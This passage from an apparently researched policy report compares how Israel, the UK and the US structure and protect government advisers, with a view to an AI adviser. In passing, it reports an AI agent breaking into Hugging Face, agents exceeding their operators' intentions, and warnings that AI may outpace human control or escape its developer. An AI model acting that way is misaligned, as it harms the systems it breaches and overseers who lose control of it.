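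Netanyahu's office objected that the Winograd commission had written its standards for decisions about war, and that a limited military operation could not need the same preparation. The Comptroller answered that the standards applied to any complex diplomatic and security question. The office's objection had some merit, since ministers cannot commission an analysis before every operation, but Netanyahu and his colleagues had known for months that this one was unusual.

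The audit also depended on written records. Because Netanyahu kept no record of his private meetings with ministers, the auditors could not establish whether anyone had made decisions in them, or what the absent ministers knew. They could show that the staff had not prepared the discussion, but could not tell whether someone had given Netanyahu the same advice in private.

### The wider audit and the replies to it

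Lindenstrauss published his findings on the flotilla in June 2012 together with a broader review of the law. The foreword to the State Comptroller of Israel's *דוח ביקורת על יישום חוק המל"ל וההתמודדות עם המשט הטורקי* (2012), which covers both, reports significant progress. Between July 2008 and June 2011, the staff became noticeably more involved in decisions on foreign and security policy. A few months after the law passed, Even had seen little change and expected little, which was too pessimistic. Some of the improvement may have come from the shock of the Lebanon war rather than from the law, but the council had existed for seven years before that war without making similar progress.

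Lindenstrauss still found substantial gaps. On many subjects, only the people who would carry out a proposal analysed it. According to Paraszczuk's *PM failed to enforce national security law*, Netanyahu had ruled that some security information should not go to the head of the staff, and the Comptroller considered this contrary to the law. The staff saw plans for new weapons only just before ministers voted on them, too late to change much. The Shin Bet and the Atomic Energy Commission objected in principle to the staff examining their projects.

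Nobody has produced findings this specific about any of the American statutory advisers described here. Congress can ask the director of the pandemic office for a report, but it has no official who routinely examines whether the President's staff kept a document from the director.

The Comptroller asked Netanyahu to have a plan drawn up quickly for closing the gaps, fill every post on the staff, and bring his office's internal rules into line with the law, but could not compel him to do so. Because the prime minister is responsible for carrying out the law, the audit's main recommendations were addressed to Netanyahu, whom it also criticised most.

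Netanyahu's office thanked the Comptroller for his work. It also said that, judged by results, Israelis were safer than they had been for many years, and that its security discussions had been unprecedented in scope and depth, Globes (2012) reported. According to The Jerusalem Post's *PM on report*, the statement did not promise to implement the findings or address the Comptroller's complaint that Netanyahu's military secretary had too much influence over work that the staff should have led. The defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted the criticism and promised corrections. Another minister, Benny Begin, told a Knesset committee the next day that "our planning was clearly wrong", according to Israel Hayom's *Minister admits*. Yaakov Amidror, who had become head of the staff after the raid, said that decision-making was already much better, though he was describing his own work.

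The Knesset's State Control Committee, which discusses the Comptroller's reports, kept returning to the subject. When it took up the 2006 audit of the old council in January 2007, it invited Netanyahu, then in opposition, according to the minutes, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 46 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2007). He almost certainly knew of the problem when he became prime minister two years later. The committee met on the 2012 report again in July 2016, six years after the flotilla. The minutes of that meeting, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 135 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2016), list three members of the Knesset as present.

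In February 2017 Lindenstrauss's successor, Yosef Shapira, published a review of decisions before and during the 2014 Gaza war. He found that even after two audits and the law, ministers in the security cabinet were making decisions with only sparse and general information about the tunnels that Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, was digging into Israel. Netanyahu and the army already considered the tunnels a serious threat.

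### The missing security concept

The longest failure to comply with the 2008 law concerned the staff's duty to assess Israel's security concept and propose updates, which it could have started without the prime minister's daily cooperation. After Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, a later Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, found that no head of the staff had ever submitted an updated concept for the security cabinet's approval, according to Ynet's *Israel lacked binding national security doctrine before October 7*. Seven people had led the staff since 2009. The staff occasionally worked on the subject and helped Netanyahu draft a concept in 2018, but the security cabinet never approved that draft.

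Netanyahu's office replied that he had presented the draft to the security cabinet and instructed the security agencies to follow it. It added that no law required a prime minister to write such a document or ministers to approve one. The second claim was a fair reading of the 2008 law, which requires the staff to draft a concept but does not require any minister to read it. The American pandemic law similarly puts nearly every duty on the director.

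Naftali Bennett, a former prime minister, told Englman that a national security concept had not come up in his decade on the security cabinet, largely because it would have forced ministers to confront the Palestinian question. Others said that approving one would oblige leaders to set priorities and answer for them. Without an approved concept, each agency developed its own. Without formal political approval, one army chief replaced a multi-year plan that the security cabinet had approved with one that cut tank brigades.

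Englman connects the missing concept to the failures of 7 October, but that link is harder to establish than the breach of the law. In the years before the attack, three prime ministers (Netanyahu, Bennett and Yair Lapid) and the head of military intelligence all said in public that Hamas was deterred or that they expected quiet. A concept that the same people approved in 2021 would probably have rested on the same belief. Israel lacked someone with the standing to challenge that belief. The staff had the legal right to do so, since its annual assessment had to go to the security cabinet, but it reported to one of the people who held the belief. An adviser on AI would face the same difficulty if the agencies, the companies and the President all thought that the developers had their models under control.

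### The strategy law of 2025

In June 2025 the Knesset turned part of this into a duty for ministers. Its *חוק אסטרטגיית הביטחון הלאומי, התשפ"ה-2025* (2025), the National Security Strategy Law, requires the staff to draft a strategy that ranks the threats and sets out ways to meet them whenever a new government takes office. The government must approve a strategy within five months or let the security cabinet do so. It then has 14 days to send the text to the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, where the prime minister or the head of the staff must present it. The strategy is secret, but the staff must publish a summary.

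If the army, a ministry or a secret service wants to propose an alternative to part of the draft, the law also requires the staff to include it in that body's own words, alongside the staff's reasoned recommendation. That body then presents the alternative to ministers itself. This goes further than the American rule for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, under which the Chairman passes on a colleague's dissent. Ministers can reject the alternatives but can't later claim they were not shown them.

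The Comptroller can easily check whether the government approved a strategy within the five-month deadline. But the law has no penalty for missing the deadline, and the duty arises only when a new government is formed, so it did not bind the government in office when the Knesset passed the law.

The head still depended on the prime minister under the new law. Tzachi Hanegbi had led the staff since 2023, through the attack and the war that followed. Netanyahu removed him in October 2025, and Hanegbi's deputy, Gil Reich, became acting head.

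## The United Kingdom: advisers without a statute

Israel's parliament put its adviser's duties into law, and Netanyahu still circumvented them. In the UK, the chief scientific adviser, the emergency panel of scientists and the government's AI experts have no basis in statute, yet ministers have often listened to them. For climate policy, however, Parliament created an advisory committee in 2008 and required the government to respond to its reports.

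### The Chief Scientific Adviser and SAGE

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and the cabinet on all scientific questions. Solly Zuckerman became the first in 1964, and the post has been based on convention ever since. The adviser runs the Government Office for Science, a small civil service unit, and leads a network of scientific advisers in the departments. Patrick Vallance held the post from 2018 to 2023, and the mathematical biologist Angela McLean succeeded him.

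In an emergency, the government can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs. Its members are mostly academics, and they change with the subject. SAGE advises COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that handles crises. The main law on emergencies, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, does not mention SAGE.

This arrangement looks weaker than what Congress gave the pandemic director, but it has a practical advantage because SAGE has no permanent post for a prime minister to leave empty. SAGE met about COVID-19 in January 2020, before the UK had confirmed a case. Over the next months Vallance and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, saw Boris Johnson often and stood beside him at televised press conferences.

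### What the COVID-19 Inquiry found

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has examined how well this worked. Its first report, in July 2024, covered preparations before the pandemic. Hallett found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough, and that advisers had too little freedom to dissent. She recommended having outsiders test the advice. She also recommended creating an independent body by statute to advise on civil emergencies, which suggests she did not think convention was enough.

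Her second report, in November 2025, covered the political decisions. She found that SAGE had produced good advice very fast, but that the government had not made its aims clear to the group. She judged the overall response "too little, too late". According to modelling that she accepted, locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The scientists themselves did not press for a lockdown until the middle of that month, so better access to Johnson alone would not have prevented the delay. Hallett recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE, places for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and prompt publication of scientific advice.

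The autumn of 2020 is a clearer case of ministers hearing advice and rejecting it. On 21 September SAGE recommended that they consider a "circuit-breaker", a lockdown of a few weeks. Johnson chose local restrictions instead. The public learned of SAGE's advice three weeks later, when the government released the minutes. England went into a second lockdown on 5 November. Hallett thought an earlier circuit-breaker might have shortened that lockdown or avoided it.

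Johnson was entitled to weigh the advice against jobs and schooling, but no rule required him to ask for it or to explain his decisions to anyone. Vallance told the Inquiry that he and his colleagues learned of a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals that summer only when the government announced it. Sean Cairncross was in much the same position when Trump cancelled the signing of the AI order, although, unlike Vallance, he had a principal adviser clause.

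### The prime minister's AI adviser

The prime minister's adviser on AI is a personal appointment, like a White House czar. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Rishi Sunak prepare the 2023 summit on AI safety, advised Keir Starmer in the first half of 2025. In a letter published after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, a parliamentary committee expressed concern that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role while chairing a public research agency.

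Jade Leung replaced him and kept her job as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). She could therefore tell the prime minister directly about tests she helped to run, a combination of roles that no American official has held.

That arrangement lasted until the end of September 2026, when Leung gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised a successor "in due course". Three weeks later Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, was still looking for one, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers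 for Downing Street* (2026), which cited The Guardian. The new adviser would also cover AI's effect on jobs and its use in public services. There is no sign that Burnham has filled the post since.

Nobody broke a law by leaving the post empty, just as nobody did when David Sacks left the White House. Burnham could still ask others, including Kanishka Narayan, the first minister for AI to attend Cabinet. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes Burnham as saying that he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a minister at that level and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. If his colleagues had not persuaded him, the Cabinet might have had nobody who worked on AI full time.

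Vallance also returned, as chair of the AI Taskforce that Burnham set up in July. He reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) names Ollie Ilott as the official in charge. The Taskforce's announced remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. As Chief Scientific Adviser, Vallance could give unwelcome advice about a policy without having to carry that policy out. He now chairs a body that has to make AI a success, so he faces a difficulty similar to Jay Clayton's at the Super Intelligence Force.

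### The AI Security Institute's place in government

Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast their systems were improving. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham dissolved that department as soon as he took office, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, and responsibility for the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. At the end of November, the footer of the institute's website still placed it in the abolished department.

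The institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Neither it nor its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a statute, but the British institute has far more money. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American budget at about $10 million a year and the British one at about eight times that. British prime ministers kept the institute because they found it useful, and Burnham has publicly credited Sunak with creating it.

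Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer about loss of control, that the institute's task is to build up evidence so that the government understands the risks. Ministers use that evidence. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to the House of Commons, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He also described agents that had gone beyond their operators' intentions, including in an incident that the institute had reported.

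The lack of a statute matters more when the institute deals with companies. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the report, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the institute depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent. A developer could refuse to show it a model. ControlAI, a campaign group, has argued that the government promised, in its response to an action plan by Clifford, to make the institute a statutory body. The government has not yet done so.

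### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and released the full text that afternoon.

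The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also told him that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. No American official clearly has the job of reporting the danger they described, loss of control. Their warning went from the testers to the head of government without passing through a department.

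Burnham had probably heard of the matter before the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated, and his office said he had also talked to the institute in the preceding days (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The timing suggests that the letter put on record what the directors had already told him, in time for the hearing. A written warning is still useful because it gives MPs something to hold him to.

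Publication also let outsiders compare the advice with the prime minister's account of it. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed to the institute the view that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by the MP Byrne (2026), provides a transcript in which those words are Burnham's own. He added them after reading out a passage in which the directors said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go.

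However, it took Burnham more than four months in office to reach this point. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes commentators who thought AI had been a minor concern for him in July, and that only the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had changed his mind. The institute was testing models throughout. Advisers without a statute can warn a prime minister as often as they like, but the cyberattack may have done as much as any warning to get his attention.

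### A cabinet committee and no AI bill

Burnham told the same hearing that he would create a Cabinet committee on AI and chair it himself. A regular meeting chaired by the prime minister provides a forum for considering the institute's findings and obliges other ministers to take an interest. But a British prime minister can create, merge or abolish such committees at will. David Cameron set up the UK's National Security Council in 2010 without an Act of Parliament.

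Burnham was less willing to legislate. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should first agree on common principles, which he hopes to secure at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, as LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Parliament's human rights committee called for a comprehensive law in September, and the government responded on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

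The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Under the bill, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. But the proposals, as the Society for Computers & Law summarises them, would not require ministers to respond to what the institute tells them.

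### The Climate Change Committee

Parliament imposed that obligation for climate policy through the Climate Change Act 2008, which created an independent Climate Change Committee. Ministers appoint its members, who are scientists, economists and other experts. The committee recommends carbon budgets, which cap the country's emissions over five-year periods, and must publish its advice. A minister who sets a budget at a different level must publish the reasons. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October.

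The sixth carbon budget, for 2033 to 2037, shows how this works. In December 2020 the committee advised cutting emissions by 78 percent from their 1990 level by 2035. Johnson's government accepted the figure in April 2021, and Parliament made it law that June. But policies did not keep up with the target, and in June 2023 the committee reported that it was less confident than a year earlier that the country would meet its targets.

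Campaign groups took the government to court over its plans and won twice, in 2022 and 2024, so ministers had to produce new ones. Both cases concerned ministers' duties under the Act to prepare adequate policies and report on them, not their duty to answer the committee. The committee's published work still gave MPs, campaigners and journalists an independent standard for judging the plans. It will not be clear until the 2030s whether the country stays within the budget.

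The committee also had no permanent chair for about two years after John Gummer, Lord Deben, left in June 2023. It kept publishing under an interim chair, Piers Forster, because its duties belong to the whole committee, whereas those of the American pandemic office belong to one director.

Even this law depends on political support. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won power. A British government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can repeal a law far more easily than a US president can persuade Congress to do so.

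### What a duty to respond adds

When a prime minister trusts the advisers, convention works quickly and with little effort. Whitty and Vallance needed no statute to reach Johnson, and the institute's directors needed none to reach Burnham within a day. The government could also move the institute closer to the prime minister in a few days, without a bill. A 2023 law fixing its place in government might have tied it to a department that no longer exists.

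The duty to respond makes the most difference when the advice is unwelcome. If it had applied to SAGE in September 2020, Johnson could still have refused a circuit-breaker, but he would have had to give his reasons while there was time for MPs to challenge them. Burnham chose to publish the institute's letter. If he had withheld it, the directors would have had no right to release it, and MPs might never have known it existed.

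The system for climate advice would need changes before it suited AI. Emissions change slowly enough that ministers can take three and a half months to reply to a yearly report, but they might need to reply the same day if an AI model escaped its developer's control. Some findings would reveal companies' secrets or show attackers what to try, so ministers might have to reply in private to a committee of MPs cleared to read those findings. If the institute's advice automatically became public, companies might stop showing it their models unless Parliament gave it a legal right to see them.

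## What the Constitution lets Congress require

Britain's Parliament passed an ordinary law requiring ministers to respond to their climate advisers. Congress works under a written constitution that gives the executive power to a single President, and presidents argue that this power includes choosing whom to consult. Congress and Barack Obama clashed over this in April 2011, when Congress tried to get rid of several of his "czars". Section 2262 of that year's spending act barred the use of federal money for a list of jobs, including the White House health reform director and the White House energy and climate adviser.

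Obama signed the act on 15 April to keep the government funded. In the White House's *Statement by the President on H.R. 1473* (2011), he claimed a "prerogative to obtain advice" from department officials and White House advisers. He argued that a law that significantly impeded this would violate the separation of powers, so the executive branch would read section 2262 as leaving the prerogative intact.

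Neither side went to court, and much of the ban applied to jobs that were already vacant. Carol Browner, the energy and climate adviser, had left, and Nancy-Ann DeParle, who had run health reform, had become a deputy chief of staff, a job the ban did not name. Congress passed similar bans in December 2011 and January 2014, and the White House repeated its objection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). The 2014 ban also covered the White House director of urban affairs and a Treasury adviser on the car industry and manufacturing.

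An article published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, called Obama's position very hard to defend. Only Congress can appropriate money, so a president has no prerogative to spend it on an adviser whom Congress has refused to fund. That is right about salaries, but a president can still take advice from people who are not on the payroll. David Sacks, for example, reportedly helped to block the AI order of May 2026 after leaving his White House job.

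### What a signing statement can do

A President may sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, but may not strike out single provisions. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the President that power. A signing statement therefore does not change the text of the law. Its practical effect is to inform officials how the President wants them to apply the law. George W. Bush used one to tell FEMA to get approval before making recommendations to Congress.

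In 2007 the Government Accountability Office checked 19 provisions to which Bush had objected in signing statements. Agencies had carried out ten as written and had not carried out six, while three had not taken effect because the circumstances they covered had not arisen. The auditors did not conclude that the statements had caused the failures. Officials can probably ignore laws on advisers more easily than most laws, because few people outside government would suffer an injury they could sue over.

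### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint "inferior" officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees, so a White House adviser needs a post created by Congress, and perhaps a Senate vote, only if the adviser is an officer.

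In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court described an officer as an appointee who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, asks whether the post is continuing and whether its holder can legally bind other people. Influence alone does not make someone an officer. The Congressional Research Service applied these tests to Obama's urban affairs director and concluded that the director was probably not an officer, because the director coordinated agencies and had influence with the President but could not legally order anyone to do anything. The drug control director also spends much of the job coordinating, but Congress let the holder hire staff and award grants, which may be enough to make the holder an officer.

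Sacks's AI post resembled the urban affairs job, so presidents can keep appointing AI czars of that kind without Senate confirmation. Congress can also create an advisory post that requires Senate confirmation, as it did for the director of the White House science office.

Congress has less choice about how an adviser is appointed if it gives the adviser real powers. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court said that an inferior officer generally works under someone whom the Senate has confirmed. An AI adviser who answered only to the President and could order a company to hand over test results would be a principal officer, and Congress could not waive the Senate vote. This casts some doubt on the appointment of the pandemic director, who needs no Senate vote but has no superior except the President. The arrangement is constitutionally safe only if the director's powers over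 staff and departments fall short of significant authority, and no court appears to have considered whether they do.

### Advice in writing and advice in confidence

The Constitution mentions presidential advice directly in only one place, the Opinions Clause, under which the President "may require the Opinion, in writing" of the head of each executive department on any subject within that department's duties. A department head who is asked has to answer, but the clause doesn't require the President to ask, read the answer or follow it.

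The 1787 Constitutional Convention considered going further, but voted down George Mason's proposal for a six-member council to advise the President. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about dismissals, Chief Justice John Roberts recalled that most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and that Alexander Hamilton had warned against putting one man under the control of others acting as his "counselors". A law requiring an adviser to speak is compatible with this history, but one requiring the President to get an adviser's agreement before using a constitutional power almost certainly would not be.

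The main case on confidential advice is *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). For decades the Justice Department had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, a professional body for lawyers, for private opinions on possible federal judges. Two campaign groups argued that the committee came under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires many outside advisory panels to meet in public and open their records. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum for the Federal Appellee*, the district court found that applying the Act would interfere with the President's ability to get confidential advice on nominees.

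The Supreme Court also ruled for the government but avoided the constitutional question. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Court will adopt a plausible reading of a law if it avoids a constitutional problem, and he read the Act as not covering the committee. Justice Anthony Kennedy and two colleagues thought the Act plainly did cover it. They would have held that applying the Act to the committee was unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives the choice of nominees to the President alone.

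The decision left Congress free to regulate many advisory bodies, but it suggests judges will read an unclear law on presidential advice in the President's favour. Kennedy's argument would also be weaker for AI. Congress has its own powers over commerce and the armed forces, so policy on dangerous models does not belong to the President alone the way nominations do. If the outsiders who take part in the Super Intelligence Force count as members, somebody could argue that its meetings should be open under the 1972 Act.

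### Testimony to Congress

In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognised executive privilege, the President's right to keep some communications with advisers secret, but held that it was not absolute. The Court ordered Richard Nixon to hand over tapes for a criminal trial. It has said much less about Congress's right to such material.

Since 1971 the Justice Department has gone beyond claiming executive privilege and argued that a President's closest aides need not appear before Congress at all, even under subpoena. Two federal trial judges rejected that argument, one in 2008 in a case about Harriet Miers, Bush's former White House counsel, and the other in 2019 in a case about Don McGahn, who had held the same job under Trump. Both cases settled before the appeals court decided whether the immunity existed.

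Senate-confirmed officials do not usually claim this immunity. The trade representative and the director of the science office testify even though they work in the Executive Office of the President. They can, though, decline to reveal what they told the President. A senator could ask a confirmed AI adviser whether a particular model was dangerous and expect an answer. But the adviser might refuse to say whether they had warned the President, and a long fight over privilege could follow.

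### Removal, from Myers to Slaughter

Apart from impeachment, the Constitution does not mention removing officials. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could remove department heads and wrote laws that assumed the President could. In 1876 Congress required the Senate's consent before a President removed certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without that consent. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, reasoning that a President must be able to remove the people who carry out the laws for him.

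Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court allowed an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law permitted removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission assisted Congress and the courts and held no executive power. Congress relied on the decision to protect the members of dozens of agencies from removal at will.

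The Supreme Court later narrowed the exception, rejecting a double layer of protection from removal inside one agency in 2010 and protection for the single head of another in 2020. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners from the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a President with subordinates he cannot work with.

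Justice Sonia Sotomayor, for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the framers did not debate one at their convention. She expected the open questions to bring "chaos" to lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. An AI adviser would have no such history. The Court found that the administration had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

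For an adviser with executive powers, these rulings mean that Congress can set a term of years but cannot make the President honour it. Roberts described limited terms as constitutional if they are "subject to Presidential removal in the interim". The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs already serves under such a term. A for-cause clause, which lists the only permitted reasons for dismissal, would be invalid for an official who wrote binding rules or sued companies. The proposed Under Secretary for AI Security would write binding rules.

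### Whether a pure adviser could be protected

The Court did not rule on officials who only give advice. Roberts accepted that not every office carries executive power and mentioned powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that may merely help Congress. A lawyer for a dismissed AI adviser could argue that someone who commands nobody has no executive power for the President to control.

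The argument has some force, but it would probably fail. Roberts also wrote that Congress may have independent agencies to assist it, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". An adviser whose first duty is to the President is plainly the President's assistant. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the rest of the majority opinion but not the part that left such questions open, so only five justices in the majority signed that part.

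A similar dispute arose when Trump removed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the President and Congress. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many disputes about government agencies, let the removals stand during the appeal. They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit removal and had used none, and that courts infer protection only for bodies that decide cases. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer told another panel in November that Congress had signalled the board's independence by taking it out of the Executive Office of the President. A drafter who wanted to protect an AI adviser from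 removal would need to state the protection in the statute, and even then it might not survive *Slaughter*.

Lower-ranking officials may be easier to protect from dismissal. On 10 November 2026, in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that requires an advisory board's approval to remove the head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. Agency leaders had tried to dismiss Michael Abramowitz from that post without asking the board. The case did not concern a presidential adviser, but it suggests that Congress could still restrict how a department dismisses the head of an AI testing centre. The *Slaughter* opinion did not settle whether Presidents can remove such officials directly, and the Supreme Court may yet take a stricter view of these protections.

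The adviser could instead work for Congress. Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, works in the Library of Congress, where she advises lawmakers and runs the Copyright Office. The Trump administration tried to dismiss her. The day after *Slaughter*, the justices let her stay while her lawsuit continued (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). In September a judge paused the suit because a pending bill would let the President appoint the office's head (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*, 2026). Congress could create a similar AI post at the same distance from the President, but its holder would then have no special claim to the President's attention.

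Rules that require notice of a dismissal are more modest. The law on inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies, requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before dismissing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice. That September a federal judge held that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The rule for the Joint Chiefs, which requires only an explanation after the dismissal, is less useful to the officer but much easier to defend in court.

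### When the post is empty

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs who may stand in when a Senate-confirmed official leaves an executive agency, including the Executive Office of the President. Normally the official's first assistant takes over. The President may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee who has worked in the agency for at least 90 days of the past year. The stand-in may usually serve for 210 days, or 300 at the start of a new administration, and may continue while the Senate considers a nominee.

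A nominee generally cannot serve in the post on an acting basis while awaiting confirmation without having already spent 90 days as its first assistant. Kirsten Davies therefore could not run the cyber director's office, but Jay Clayton could because he had already been confirmed for another post.

The Act would do little to keep an AI adviser in place. It does not require the President to nominate anyone. It applies when an official "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. Lawyers disagree about whether that includes a dismissal, and the wording hardly fits a post that nobody has ever held, such as the 2007 coordinator on weapons of mass destruction.

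Its penalty is also poorly suited to advisory work. If someone serves unlawfully, some of that person's official acts have no legal effect, and people harmed by those acts can challenge them. Perlmutter's case depends partly on whether an official was serving lawfully. Her lawyers argue in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction Preserving Register of Copyrights* (2026) that only the Librarian of Congress could remove her and that Todd Blanche was not lawfully serving as acting librarian. But advice has no legal effect, so if an unqualified stand-in told the President that a dangerous model was safe, there would be nothing for a court to void.

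Administrations can also avoid the Act by delegating duties. Unless a law reserves a duty to one official, the department head can usually delegate it to someone else, who performs it without the title of acting head. Cameron Hamilton held a temporary title of this kind at FEMA.

### Why a court is unlikely to step in

If Congress created an AI adviser and the President named nobody, a safety group that sued would first have to show an injury of its own, as with the pandemic office. A general fear of dangerous AI would not be enough. Individual members of Congress would also have difficulty suing, since the Supreme Court held in 1997 that a few legislators usually cannot sue over a loss of power that the whole institution shares.

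A judge who got past that would still have to order the President to act. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall called nomination "the sole act of the President" and completely voluntary. In 1867 the Court refused Mississippi's request to stop Andrew Johnson from enforcing laws the state considered unconstitutional, holding that it could not direct how a President uses his judgement in carrying out the laws. In the privacy board case, the D.C. Circuit said that making a President work with principal officers he had removed is "obviously disruptive" and interferes with his power to supervise the executive branch.

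The D.C. Circuit could help Abramowitz because he had lost a specific job, officials had skipped a step named in the law, and the order bound his agency's leaders. A President's duty to listen to an adviser has none of these features. If a President attended every briefing but ignored the advice, a judge could not tell that the President had failed to listen.

### Which provisions would hold

Congress can clearly create a post for an AI adviser, place it in a department or the Executive Office, define its duties and require Senate consent to the appointment. It decides whether to fund the post, and it can require regular reports on facts and on the office's work. It can set a term of years that leaves the President free to dismiss the adviser, and it can probably require an explanation after a dismissal. None of this ensures that the President will nominate someone, but a President who resists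 these requirements has to do so publicly.

Presidents argue that a narrow list of mandatory qualifications would let Congress choose officials for them. But the majority in *Myers* accepted "reasonable and relevant qualifications", and presidents mostly comply with them. In 1995 Congress barred people who had represented foreign governments in trade disputes from becoming US Trade Representative. The Justice Department called the rule unconstitutional the next year, yet Congress passed waivers for the nominees of Bill Clinton in 1997 and Trump in 2017. Requiring several years' work on AI or national security would probably be constitutional, though a requirement that only a handful of people could meet might not be.

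Whether Congress can give the official a right to attend National Security Council meetings is harder to judge. Congress has named the council's members since 1947, and no court has struck the list down, but a President could object that having to admit the official intrudes on confidential advice. Presidents can also avoid the question by holding the real discussion elsewhere. Harry Truman, who signed the 1947 Act, attended only 12 of the council's first 57 meetings.

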